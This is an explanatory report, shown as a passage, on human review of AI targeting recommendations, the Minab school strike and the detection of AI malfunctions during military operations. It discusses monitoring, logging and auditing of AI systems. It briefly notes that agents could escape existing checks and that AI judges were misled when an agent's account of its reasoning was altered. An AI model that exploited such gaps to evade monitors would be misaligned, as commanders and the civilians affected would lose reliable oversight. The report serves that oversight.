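One person spending 20 seconds on each recommendation could review 1,000 of them in 5.6 hours, within a single shift. At 30 minutes each, the review would take 500 hours. To finish in a day, a headquarters would need about 21 analysts on duty at all times, or 42 working 12-hour shifts without breaks. If a second analyst had to repeat each review, it would need 84.

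These figures assume that staff approve every recommendation. If they reject one in three, they have to review 1,500 to get 1,000 targets, which takes 750 hours. Adding analysts would not give more time to the commander who makes the final decisions. Making 1,000 decisions in a day, without sleep, would leave the commander 86 seconds for each.

Just Security, a website on law and national security, questions how much scrutiny staff could realistically have given the targets on the first day of the war with Iran. That day is probably a poor guide to wartime review, because planners had drawn up targets beforehand. Three or four analysts working ordinary hours could give 1,000 targets half an hour each in a month. But these reviews can go out of date. A building that was an ammunition store in January may shelter families by the end of February, so somebody has to check it again before the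 strike. Targets found during the war have to go through the whole process in hours.

A force can save time by sorting the targets. If 800 isolated radars and launchers get five minutes of review each and 200 targets near civilians get an hour, the total falls to 267 hours, or about 11 people at a time. This seems a sensible use of scarce analysts if the sorting is accurate. But if the database wrongly lists an inhabited building as an empty store, the building goes into the five-minute group, where analysts are least likely to catch the error.

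### When approval adds information

In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, Admiral Brad Cooper said humans will always make the final decisions. That would be true even if an officer approved every recommendation. Approval adds information only if the officer is more likely to approve a correct recommendation than a wrong one.

If 900 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are correct and the reviewer approves them all, 90 per cent of the approved targets are correct. If the reviewer rejects every fifth recommendation without looking at it, the force attacks fewer targets but the share stays at 90 per cent. A reviewer who approves 95 per cent of the correct recommendations and 30 per cent of the wrong ones passes 855 correct targets and 30 wrong ones, which raises the share to almost 97 per cent. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of careful review. To judge the review, a force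 has to find out which of the rejected targets were wrong.

Reviewers cannot catch a machine's errors from a label and a confidence score. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, imagines a naval intelligence officer whose screen labels an approaching vessel as an attack craft, with 94 per cent confidence. The officer has time to read the number but not to check whether the radio signal came from the same vessel as the image, or whether the training data included that type of hull seen from that angle. The system records an approval even though the officer has made neither check and has only delayed the process by a few seconds.

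To do better, this officer would need the original image with its date, a list of the sources the software had combined, and any evidence against the match. Someone would also have to be able to check the match by sending a drone or asking another ship, and to hold fire until the answer came. The authority to reject a match matters as much as access to this information. If an officer must justify every rejection to a superior but can approve with one click, the procedure makes approval easier.

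Human review also involves more than one person. As the Army officer Matthew Fecteau writes in Global Security Review, analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target and commanders decide. If each of three reviewers independently catches half the errors, only about 12 of every 100 get through. But if only the analyst checks the image, and the lawyer and the commander read the analyst's summary, they will probably miss whatever the analyst missed. Closer to 50 errors will then get through, even though three people approved each target.

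### Training, second sources and uncertainty

Training probably helps, but its content matters. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A one-hour introduction to a targeting tool could therefore increase misplaced trust. The Patriot crew of 2003 had learned in training to trust the system. A more promising approach is to let analysts practise on realistic cases where the software is occasionally wrong, then tell them which errors they missed.

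Checking against an independent source is the strongest remedy, because nobody has to follow the software's reasoning. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that people who double-check AI can catch every mistake, particularly when a model draws on thousands of pieces of data. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* quotes Khlaaf saying that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation". The objection is convincing if the reviewer has to retrace how the model reached its answer, but an analyst who sends a drone to look at the target, as in the illustration of Rule 31 G, does not need to know anything about the model.

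Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House on 17 July 2026. The bill would require a human decision before lethal force and a comparison of AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Such a rule needs to define the second source carefully, because an analyst may regard a drone video as independent even though another model chose which minutes of it to show.

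Screens can also display how uncertain a recommendation is. The cadets' behaviour suggests that military users respond to information about reliability, but this did not protect them in the experiment because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten recommendations marked 0.9 are correct. Calibration can fail when a model is used in a new country, which is when users most need a warning. A plain statement such as "newest image 11 days old" or "one source only" is easier to verify than a score, and it shows the analyst what to look for. Kahn and colleagues also cite research that found both simplistic and very demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. The most effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. One way to do that would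 be to hide the software's label until the analyst has entered their own, as the West Point survey did.

### A five-second minimum

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react faster. ARI argues that without a few seconds to process what is happening, an operator can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice. The rule would also make human involvement the default, so a commander would need a reason to do without it.

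Five seconds is long enough to stop a weapon that is visibly heading for an ambulance, but too short to establish who is in a building. The West Point participants had at least seven seconds to compare three features of one aircraft, and critics of Lavender regard a 20-second review as a rubber stamp. At five seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 attacks in less than an hour and a half. As worded, ARI's proposal applies to autonomous engagements, so it would not slow down a targeting cell that uses decision-support software.

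Investigators can use a log to check compliance with a fixed minimum review time, but not with "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, commanders in a hurry may treat five seconds as legally sufficient, and an officer who waited that long could claim to have exercised judgment. A better rule might set the minimum by type of target and count only the time after the operator has opened the evidence.

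ARI does not rely on the five seconds alone. It warns that operators cannot consistently recognise a model's failures in real time, so it wants suppliers to document known failures, suitable uses and representative training data before they win a contract. Operators would then have information to use during those five seconds. ARI also claims that supervision in realistic conditions "systematically" turns into rubber-stamping. This goes further than the experimental evidence, since the cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received.

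### The hearing in September 2026

At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The Russian news site Lenta.ru, summarising Oliverio's report, describes the main concern as whether the person who decides has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

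A serious objection to this testimony is that people also choose wrong targets without AI, so the fair comparison is between trained staff who use the software and equally trained staff who do not. Staff who use it may well make fewer errors, because software does not get tired and can search every image of a site when an analyst has time for only three. Even if the software is less accurate overall, it can help when its mistakes differ from those of the people using it, because they can recheck the cases where they and the software disagree.

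The West Point experiment cannot settle this. Its participants gave an answer before they received advice, so their accuracy with and without AI could in principle be compared. But the advice was wrong half the time, so the comparison would be a poor test of any useful tool. A military force could run a better test in an exercise by randomly assigning similar teams to work with or without the software, giving both the same mix of real targets, decoys and civilian sites, and counting the wrong targets each team approved and the real ones it missed. The teams would have to work at the pace of a real operation, because results from half-hour reviews would be little guide to how well a headquarters catches errors in 20 seconds.

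## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and the American target database apparently still listed it as a military site ten years after Iran had fenced it off. The evidence so far points far more to stale data and missed checks than to an AI malfunction. But most of what is publicly known about the mistake comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published its investigation.

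### The strike and the number of dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. When the news reached Minab, staff at the school phoned parents to collect their children, according to a reconstruction by the news agency AP. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a father quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit.

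The physical evidence of American responsibility is strong. Amnesty International (2026) concluded that the weapon was probably a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only American forces use in this war, based on missile remnants and videos of strikes on the base. It also found that the school was hit individually, in an attack that struck 12 other structures in the base. President Trump blamed Iran a week after the strike, and in the summer he still said, "I don't think it was us."

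Al Jazeera has asked whether the United States targeted the school deliberately. A precise hit suggests that the missile had the building's coordinates, but it does not show that the people who approved them knew the building was a school. An American official told AP that the staff who developed the target did not know this. Some pupils were children of Revolutionary Guard officers from the base, but that does not make the school a lawful target.

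The number of missiles that hit the school is unknown. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first, partly because, by its account, the calls to parents began then. AP places the calls before the attack. The father told the Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds, and if he is right, nobody had time to reassess the target.

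Counts of the dead also differ. Airwars, which records civilian harm, identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 staff members. AP reports that Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cites Iranian state media as reporting 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 teachers, while the Post cites state media for at least 175. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. In July, 25 Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that at least 175 people were killed, including about 120 children.

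The accounts may disagree partly because some give 168 as the total and others give it as the number of children. Airwars' count is the best documented because it is based on names, though it could miss unidentified victims.

### From naval base to school

Iran separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that the watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Post found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from 2017. These changes are well established, and anyone could have checked them online.

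People briefed on the preliminary investigation told the Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the American database of potential targets, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. The exact label is uncertain. One of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory, while other accounts describe a naval facility. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current, in this case probably the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

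The building's entry was out of date, despite a rule that should have kept it current. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA analyst who said in a documentary that staff had to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. On that schedule, the building would have come up for review two or three times after its conversion. The analyst said that colleagues repeatedly warned their superiors about neglected records, but that they considered the upkeep acceptable. If so, the agency was not following its own procedure. However, the rule may not have covered this building, because the analyst also said that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran.

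The database itself made updates harder. It dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the DIA's old system could not meet current needs, and its replacement is years late. Iran's navy was also a low priority for the DIA, which focused on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

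In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, according to the press reports that the senators summarised. But the analyst entered the note in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, and nobody corrected the database entry.

This failure looks most like a missing procedure. When two systems are not connected, someone must be clearly responsible for copying corrections from one to the other, and no such duty appears in the published accounts. If one existed, several people neglected it. More frequent reviews would not have solved the problem, because the people who reviewed the site did not update the record that strike planners used.

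The images were old, but an analyst who examined them closely, without assuming that the label was right, would probably still have recognized a school. The Decoder, citing the Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the play area and separate entrances had been visible for at least two years.

The no-strike list was a separate safeguard, but Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told AP that officials knew it was out of date. He said his office stopped updating it after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. ProPublica reports that Trump officials also sidelined a broader plan to reduce civilian deaths. According to TribLive, Central Command's spokesman denied that the command had only one person left working on civilian protection, but gave no other figure. The cuts may have removed a chance to catch the error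 in 2025, but they cannot explain why the analyst's remark had no effect in the years before that.

### The warnings and the coordinates

Central Command had another chance to catch the mistake while it prepared for the war. The platform staff used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN investigation. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

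If these sources are right, people skipped a check that the software had prompted them to make, but it is less clear that they broke a rule. The Decoder describes vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target, as optional, and says it is unclear whether Central Command did it. But Just Security reads American doctrine as requiring current data and a review of all available intelligence. If commanders were allowed to dismiss the alerts without a new check, the procedure itself was too weak.

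The number of alerts also matters, but no official has disclosed it. An alert would have drawn attention to this building if only one entry in a hundred had one, but if most of the Iranian entries were old enough to trigger one, commanders would have learned only that their list was in poor condition.

Lack of time is a weak excuse for the strike, because the building could not move and, as the senators noted, the administration had spent weeks planning the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers would normally have looked at such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

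Officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to the Times and Cohen and colleagues. The coordinates seem to have been correct for the building, but the description attached to them was wrong. Officers were supposed to check the DIA's information and update anything old with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why this had not happened.

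Later approvals offered little protection because they relied on the same entry. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who started from the DIA's classification would not have found the error. The Post reports that a three-star commander usually approves targets, but nobody has said publicly who approved this one.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security agrees that such a failure can itself violate the law. It considers a war crimes case unlikely to succeed because prosecutors would have to prove intent, and suggests that dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge. That assessment assumed nobody had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. The alerts CNN describes strengthen the case for negligence, but they apparently warned that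 the data was old, not that the building was a school.

### What is known about AI's role

Investigators examined whether AI models or other software had caused the error, but officials told the Times that this was unlikely and blamed an ordinary human mistake. Their testimony is fairly direct, but they were anonymous, and the formal investigation had just begun when the Times published their remarks on 11 March.

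Other accounts give AI a larger role. The Post credits Maven with finding and ranking targets for the campaign. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been "added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision", but in the same article calls AI's role in the strike unclear. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site was probably already on an older target list.

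These accounts are compatible if Maven retrieved a years-old entry written by people and put it on the list for the first day. The software would then have failed by passing on an existing error, but it would not have malfunctioned. None of the accounts mentions a malfunction, such as a vision model labelling a new image of the playground as a vehicle park.

It is unclear which language model was involved in the campaign's targeting. The Decoder says that Claude, within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey say that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours. Neither figure shows whether the school was among those targets. Maven's logs might settle the question if they record whether the system recommended the building, what data it displayed and who opened the file.

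### Could AI have prevented the strike?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can search far more material than a team of analysts and a simple internet search would have found the school. Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

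This kind of check could take little time. If it had flagged one in ten of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day, and each flag took half an hour to review, analysts would have needed 50 hours, little more than a week's work for one person. Analysts would still have to judge each case, since an enemy could list an ammunition store online as a school. But for a fixed building with years of satellite images, they could probably tell whether the listing was accurate.

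The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that AI targeting platforms can already flag the age of data and prompt users to bring in newer images, so a failure to configure them properly would have been preventable. CNN's later reporting suggests that the alerts worked and that commanders overrode them, so they might have overridden another alert too. It would be safer for the software to keep an old entry off the strike list until somebody had recorded a new check. Connecting the tool that held the analyst's remark to the target database, which does not require AI, would also have helped.

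Woodcock and Dorsey, by contrast, argue that AI turned faulty intelligence into strikes at unprecedented speed and left people fewer opportunities to verify it. They defend "friction" in the process because it gives staff time to doubt what they see. Some testimony supports them. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale.

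This kind of error can happen without AI, however. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA supplied wrong targeting data based partly on outdated maps. The agency's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for these jobs. Checking would therefore have been difficult even in a slower campaign.

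The argument about tempo is more convincing when it is about the number of strikes. If software lets a headquarters plan 1,000 strikes for the first day instead of 100, and the number of analysts stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention. A naval base 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz might well have been on the shorter list too, but analysts would have had more time to notice the school beside it. To test this explanation, investigators would need to know how many people were checking targets, how long they spent on each, and whether anyone opened a recent image of the base.

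### The investigation

The military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site, an official told AP. Analysts finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible. Reuters reported the likely American role on 5 March (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 March Hegseth announced a comprehensive investigation (The Spokesman-Review, *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*). The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named.

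The general submitted an initial report in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", but his command kept the report for further review.

The third stage of battle damage assessment had not begun by early July. At this stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called its absence unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. An American official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace it, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. One could reasonably keep the DIA at a distance, since the error began in its database. But one source said both reviews could have run at once, with the DIA's analysis serving only as evidence.

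The sources suspected a political motive for the secrecy. In 2025 a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Central Command shared what it learned from interviews about Minab with only a handful of officers, so other commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could not use it to avoid a similar mistake.

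The senators demanded the full report by 20 July, along with a public version and a plan to prevent another such strike. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, also told AP that Congress had not received enough information. That month Trump said he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a mid-October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the Minab report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

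## How can AI malfunctions be detected during operations?

Staff can spot some malfunctions at once, such as when half the detections disappear after an update. A modest rise in wrong identifications is much harder to notice, because staff seldom learn whether a particular recommendation was right. The mistake at Minab was discovered because parents, journalists and satellite images all showed that the building was a school. If the missile had destroyed an empty warehouse that the database listed as an ammunition store, people might never have discovered the error. The best way to detect such errors is to have independent analysts check a random sample of recommendations, but this takes a lot of work, so a force also needs quicker, cruder warnings.

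### What can go wrong, and what people would see

In 2012, the first edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 listed coding errors, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. A jammed link or a broken camera can produce the same symptoms on an analyst's screen as a malfunction of the AI itself, so monitoring has to cover these problems too.

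Drift may have no obvious symptom. When snow covers a region, a model trained on dry fields may find fewer vehicles, and an analyst could mistake this for a drop in activity. The model's confidence scores for the vehicles it does find may stay high. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an older experiment in which the actual success rate was nearer 25 per cent. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that developers had trained the program on sensor data from one vantage point and then used it on data from another. A model's confidence scores are therefore an unreliable way to detect malfunctions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models advising commanders may also drift in ways that operators cannot detect.

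Jamming is usually easy to see, because the video breaks up or the link fails. Spoofing is less obvious, because a false satellite-navigation signal can shift a drone's reported position by hundreds of metres while the display looks normal. Staff would notice only if they compared the position with landmarks or another navigation system. A good decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, may leave nothing odd in the software's records, because the model scores it highly as a real launcher. To catch it, an analyst needs other evidence, such as whether a heavy vehicle has left tracks in the mud.

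Faulty sensors can mislead software that works correctly. If a camera has shifted on its mount, the model may put a box around the right lorry but give coordinates 80 metres away. An analyst might notice that all the vehicles on the map appear beside the road, and an engineer who sorts the errors by aircraft would find that they come from one drone. A wrong clock is harder to spot, because it can make an old image look new.

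Faulty updates are the easiest to trace, because engineers know when each one was installed. They can run the old and new versions on the same images and see which labels change. Operators might notice a sudden jump in the number of objects labeled as launchers, but if nobody has told them about the update, they may conclude that the enemy has brought in more.

A language model can invent a fact, such as a mention of a missile unit in an intercepted call. An analyst can catch this by checking the transcript. Omissions are harder to catch, because nothing on the screen shows that a summary left out a sentence about families moving into a building. To an engineer, both errors look like a normal request and answer. Human Rights Watch warns that unreliable conclusions may be invisible both to the user and in later reports. This is likely if the reports repeat the summary.

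Connected programs can also fail together even when each seems to work on its own. An image model might label a well-drilling lorry as a launcher and store the result in a shared database. A second program then finds the entry and lists it as intelligence that supports the label. The analyst sees two sources that both come from the same mistake.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines such problems in AI agents, which are programs built around AI models that carry out a series of steps, such as searching databases and passing work to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence continuously and present options to commanders. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and surveillance. Each plan is sound on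 its own, but the plans may assume different timetables, and the fault appears only when someone combines them.

In another scenario, a system tracks activity at sea over several watches and stores its own guesses alongside the sensor reports. The officer who takes over cannot tell the guesses from the reports. The system's behaviour changes as its memory fills, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. The paper reviewed 240 documented testing practices, not a system in service, so it shows how agents could escape existing checks but not how often they do.

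### Why staff seldom learn the truth

Battle damage assessment can confirm that a missile destroyed a building without confirming that it was the right building. A drone that returns after the strike may film a collapsed roof and any ammunition exploding inside, but the absence of further explosions proves little about what the building held. If the target file wrongly lists the building as an ammunition store, an analyst who starts from that file will probably record a destroyed ammunition store, and a second document will then support the error.

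Assessment also covers only the targets that a force attacked. Staff rarely send a drone to check whether a lorry they rejected was a launcher. If reviewers cut the share of wrong targets from 10 per cent to about 3, even a perfect assessment of the strikes would show only the lower figure. That figure might not change if the software got worse while the reviewers became more careful.

Software can also fail by missing objects. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions, defines separate measures for false identifications and missed objects. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are what the software says they are, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Checking only flagged objects measures precision, but to estimate recall, analysts also have to search images in which the software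 found nothing. This is especially important for software that looks for civilians near a target, because civilians it misses generate no alert to check.

War makes malfunctions harder to detect. A drone that flies into its target destroys its own camera, and if the enemy has jammed the link, nobody sees its last images. Enemy troops also adapt. If they notice that launchers hidden in barns keep getting hit, they will hide them elsewhere, and the cases that analysts verified last month become a poor guide to the system's accuracy this month.

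Civilian users of AI have a milder version of this problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, draws on three expert workshops and a review of 87 papers. It cites research which found that the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once the system is in use. But a bank usually learns eventually whether a borrower repaid a loan, while a targeting staff may never get access to the site of a strike.

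### Logs and replay

Investigators can examine a recommendation later only if they can reconstruct what the software received and what its user saw. For each recommendation, a useful log would record:

- the inputs, their sources and the time when each sensor collected them
- the model version, its settings and anything it drew from stored memory
- the output, the confidence score and any warnings on the screen
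- each person's decision, how long it took, which evidence they opened and why they rejected a target

Richard and colleagues consider it essential to record when analysts reject a target and why. A rising approval rate could mean that the software has improved, or that analysts have stopped checking it. If the log shows that analysts now approve targets without opening the image, the second explanation is more likely.

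A good log also lets engineers replay a suspicious case. They save every answer the software received from databases and other programs, and feed them back in when they run it again. If the old version labels a lorry correctly and the new one labels it a launcher, the update probably caused the error. If both versions get it wrong, engineers should check the camera, the weather or the training data. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so engineers have to run a case involving one many times to learn how much its answers normally vary. In one of the scenarios, two staffs with the same information get different plans from the same system, though neither has made a mistake.

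Replay reproduces only what the log captured, and complete logs are hard to keep. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that records were scattered across separate systems. A target recommendation may pass through a drone, a data centre and a fire-control network, each with its own clock and security rules. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires auditable data sources only for weapons, so most decision-support software falls outside that rule.

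### Warnings that need no verified answers

Some checks work even when nobody knows whether a recommendation was right. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a vector, that describes its shapes and textures. Monitoring software can measure how far the vectors of new images are from those of the training images. If snow falls or a lens fogs up, the distance usually grows, and the software can warn staff before anyone has verified a target.

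The Navy has tried this kind of monitoring in AMMO, a project for underwater drones that search for mines and other objects. An official told Latent AI, one of the project's five suppliers, that a model that works off Hawaii may struggle in the Red Sea because the seabed looks different. *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*, from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, describes a tool that monitors vectors to detect drift. DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes another that groups similar data so that developers can identify new targets faster.

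AMMO also cut model updates to a few days, which the Navy demonstrated in an exercise in autumn 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. This is good evidence that engineers can repair a model quickly once they know it needs repair, but it doesn't show how many problems the monitoring tools caught or missed, or how often they raised false alarms. The Army Research Laboratory has also studied how to tell when its object-recognition models lose accuracy. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models* proposes a measure that combines AI with human input to alert users and support retraining.

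Checks for unfamiliar data can raise false alarms, since a model may recognise tanks perfectly well in snow even if it was not trained on images of snow. They can also miss errors when the data looks familiar, as when an enemy builds a decoy to look exactly like the real thing. These checks are therefore better at detecting weather, new terrain and broken cameras than deception.

Simple rules can catch some other faults while the software runs. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this approach, called "runtime assurance", among its test methods, and CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, names tools for it in a presentation on testing AI. For instance, a small separate program could block any recommendation whose coordinates lie outside the permitted zone or whose image has a future date. It would not detect that a farmer's lorry inside the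 zone had been wrongly identified as a military target.

A force can also detect malfunctions by comparing the outputs of two models. *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car that switches to a predefined safe state if its two models classify an object differently. A targeting system could similarly withhold a recommendation until an analyst has looked at it. Air defence has no equally safe state, because holding fire can get people killed too. Agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right if both learned from the same images. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on the same underlying model can fail together for the same reason.

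Running a new version of an AI system alongside the old method is safer than switching at once. Both receive the same live data for a few weeks, but staff act only on the old method's results. Analysts then examine the cases where the two disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree, since both may be wrong. If 20 people with software now do the work of 2,000, a force could hardly duplicate everything this way, but it could have a small team search one sector by hand.

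After the switch, engineers can keep a frozen copy of the version they tested and regularly run it on a sample of live data. If the frozen copy and the working system start giving different answers, something in the working system has changed, such as its accumulated memory. This check would detect the problem in the scenario at sea, where the version number stays the same, but it would miss ordinary drift, because the snow would cause both copies to make the same mistakes.

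### How many cases does an audit need?

To learn the software's actual error rate, somebody has to verify its recommendations. A computer could select one in ten at random, before anyone decides whether to act on them. Analysts from outside the targeting cell would then examine each case without seeing the software's label. They need evidence that the software did not use, such as footage from a new drone flight. They should also check a few images in which the software found nothing.

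Suppose that 5 per cent of identifications are normally wrong, and the force wants to know whether this has risen to 10 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the rise. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power. A standard formula gives the number of verified cases, *n*:

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 150

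The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and represent the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. The square roots reflect how much the number of errors varies by chance at each error rate. The last bracket is the size of the rise, and because the formula squares it, small rises take far more cases to detect. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent would take about 540 cases, while detecting a rise to 20 per cent would take about 25.

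If analysts verify one recommendation in ten, they need about 1,500 recommendations to collect 150 cases. A headquarters that receives 200 a day would wait seven and a half days. At the higher error rate, the software would have made about 150 wrong identifications by then, 75 more than usual. Analysts could halve the wait by verifying one in five, but they would have twice as many to check each day.

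The formula is an approximation, because errors come in whole numbers. If staff raise the alarm at 12 errors in 150 cases, the risk of a false alarm is about 7 per cent and the chance of catching the rise is 83 per cent. If they wait for a thirteenth error, the risk falls to 4 per cent and the chance to 75 per cent.

More seriously, the calculation treats the auditors as always right. In the Pentagon's comparison with Maven, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time. If the auditors did no better, and were equally likely to err in either direction, they would report about 19 per cent of identifications as wrong when the true figure was 5 per cent, and about 23 per cent when it was 10 per cent. Detecting such a small difference would take about 870 cases. Auditors therefore need better evidence and more time than the analysts whose work they check.

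A language model acting as a judge could help human auditors find additional suspicious cases, as long as the auditors also keep checking their random sample. Richard and colleagues think such judges are better suited to sorting cases than to certifying a system. They cite research in which changing an agent's account of its reasoning, but not its actions, raised some AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

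### Why the sample has to be random

Verifying only the targets that are easiest to check can completely hide a rise in the error rate. For example, a system might recommend 1,000 targets, 800 in open country and 200 in towns. If 5 per cent of those in open country are wrong (40) and 30 per cent of those in towns are wrong (60), the overall error rate is 10 per cent. Analysts verify 100 recommendations in open country because drones already patrol there. They find about five errors and conclude that the error rate has not risen.

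Selective checking can also make a tool seem less accurate than it is. If analysts verify only the recommendations that operators found suspicious, they will probably find many errors and may withdraw a tool that works as well as it ever did.

Analysts can check the same number of randomly chosen cases in each area, even if one area produces most of the recommendations. For example, if 80 per cent of recommendations concern open country and 20 per cent concern towns, they could check 50 cases from each and find that about 5 per cent are wrong in open country and 30 per cent in towns. Weighting these rates by each area's share of recommendations gives an overall error rate of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent. The separate rates also show that errors are more common in towns, although 50 cases per area give only a rough estimate.

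Analysts will be unable to check some of the selected sites, for instance because of enemy air defences. They should record these sites as unverified and not replace them with ones that are easier to check. If they cannot verify a third of the sites, they do not know the error rate for a third of the recommendations, and a commander should see the unverified share next to the result.

### Reports from operators

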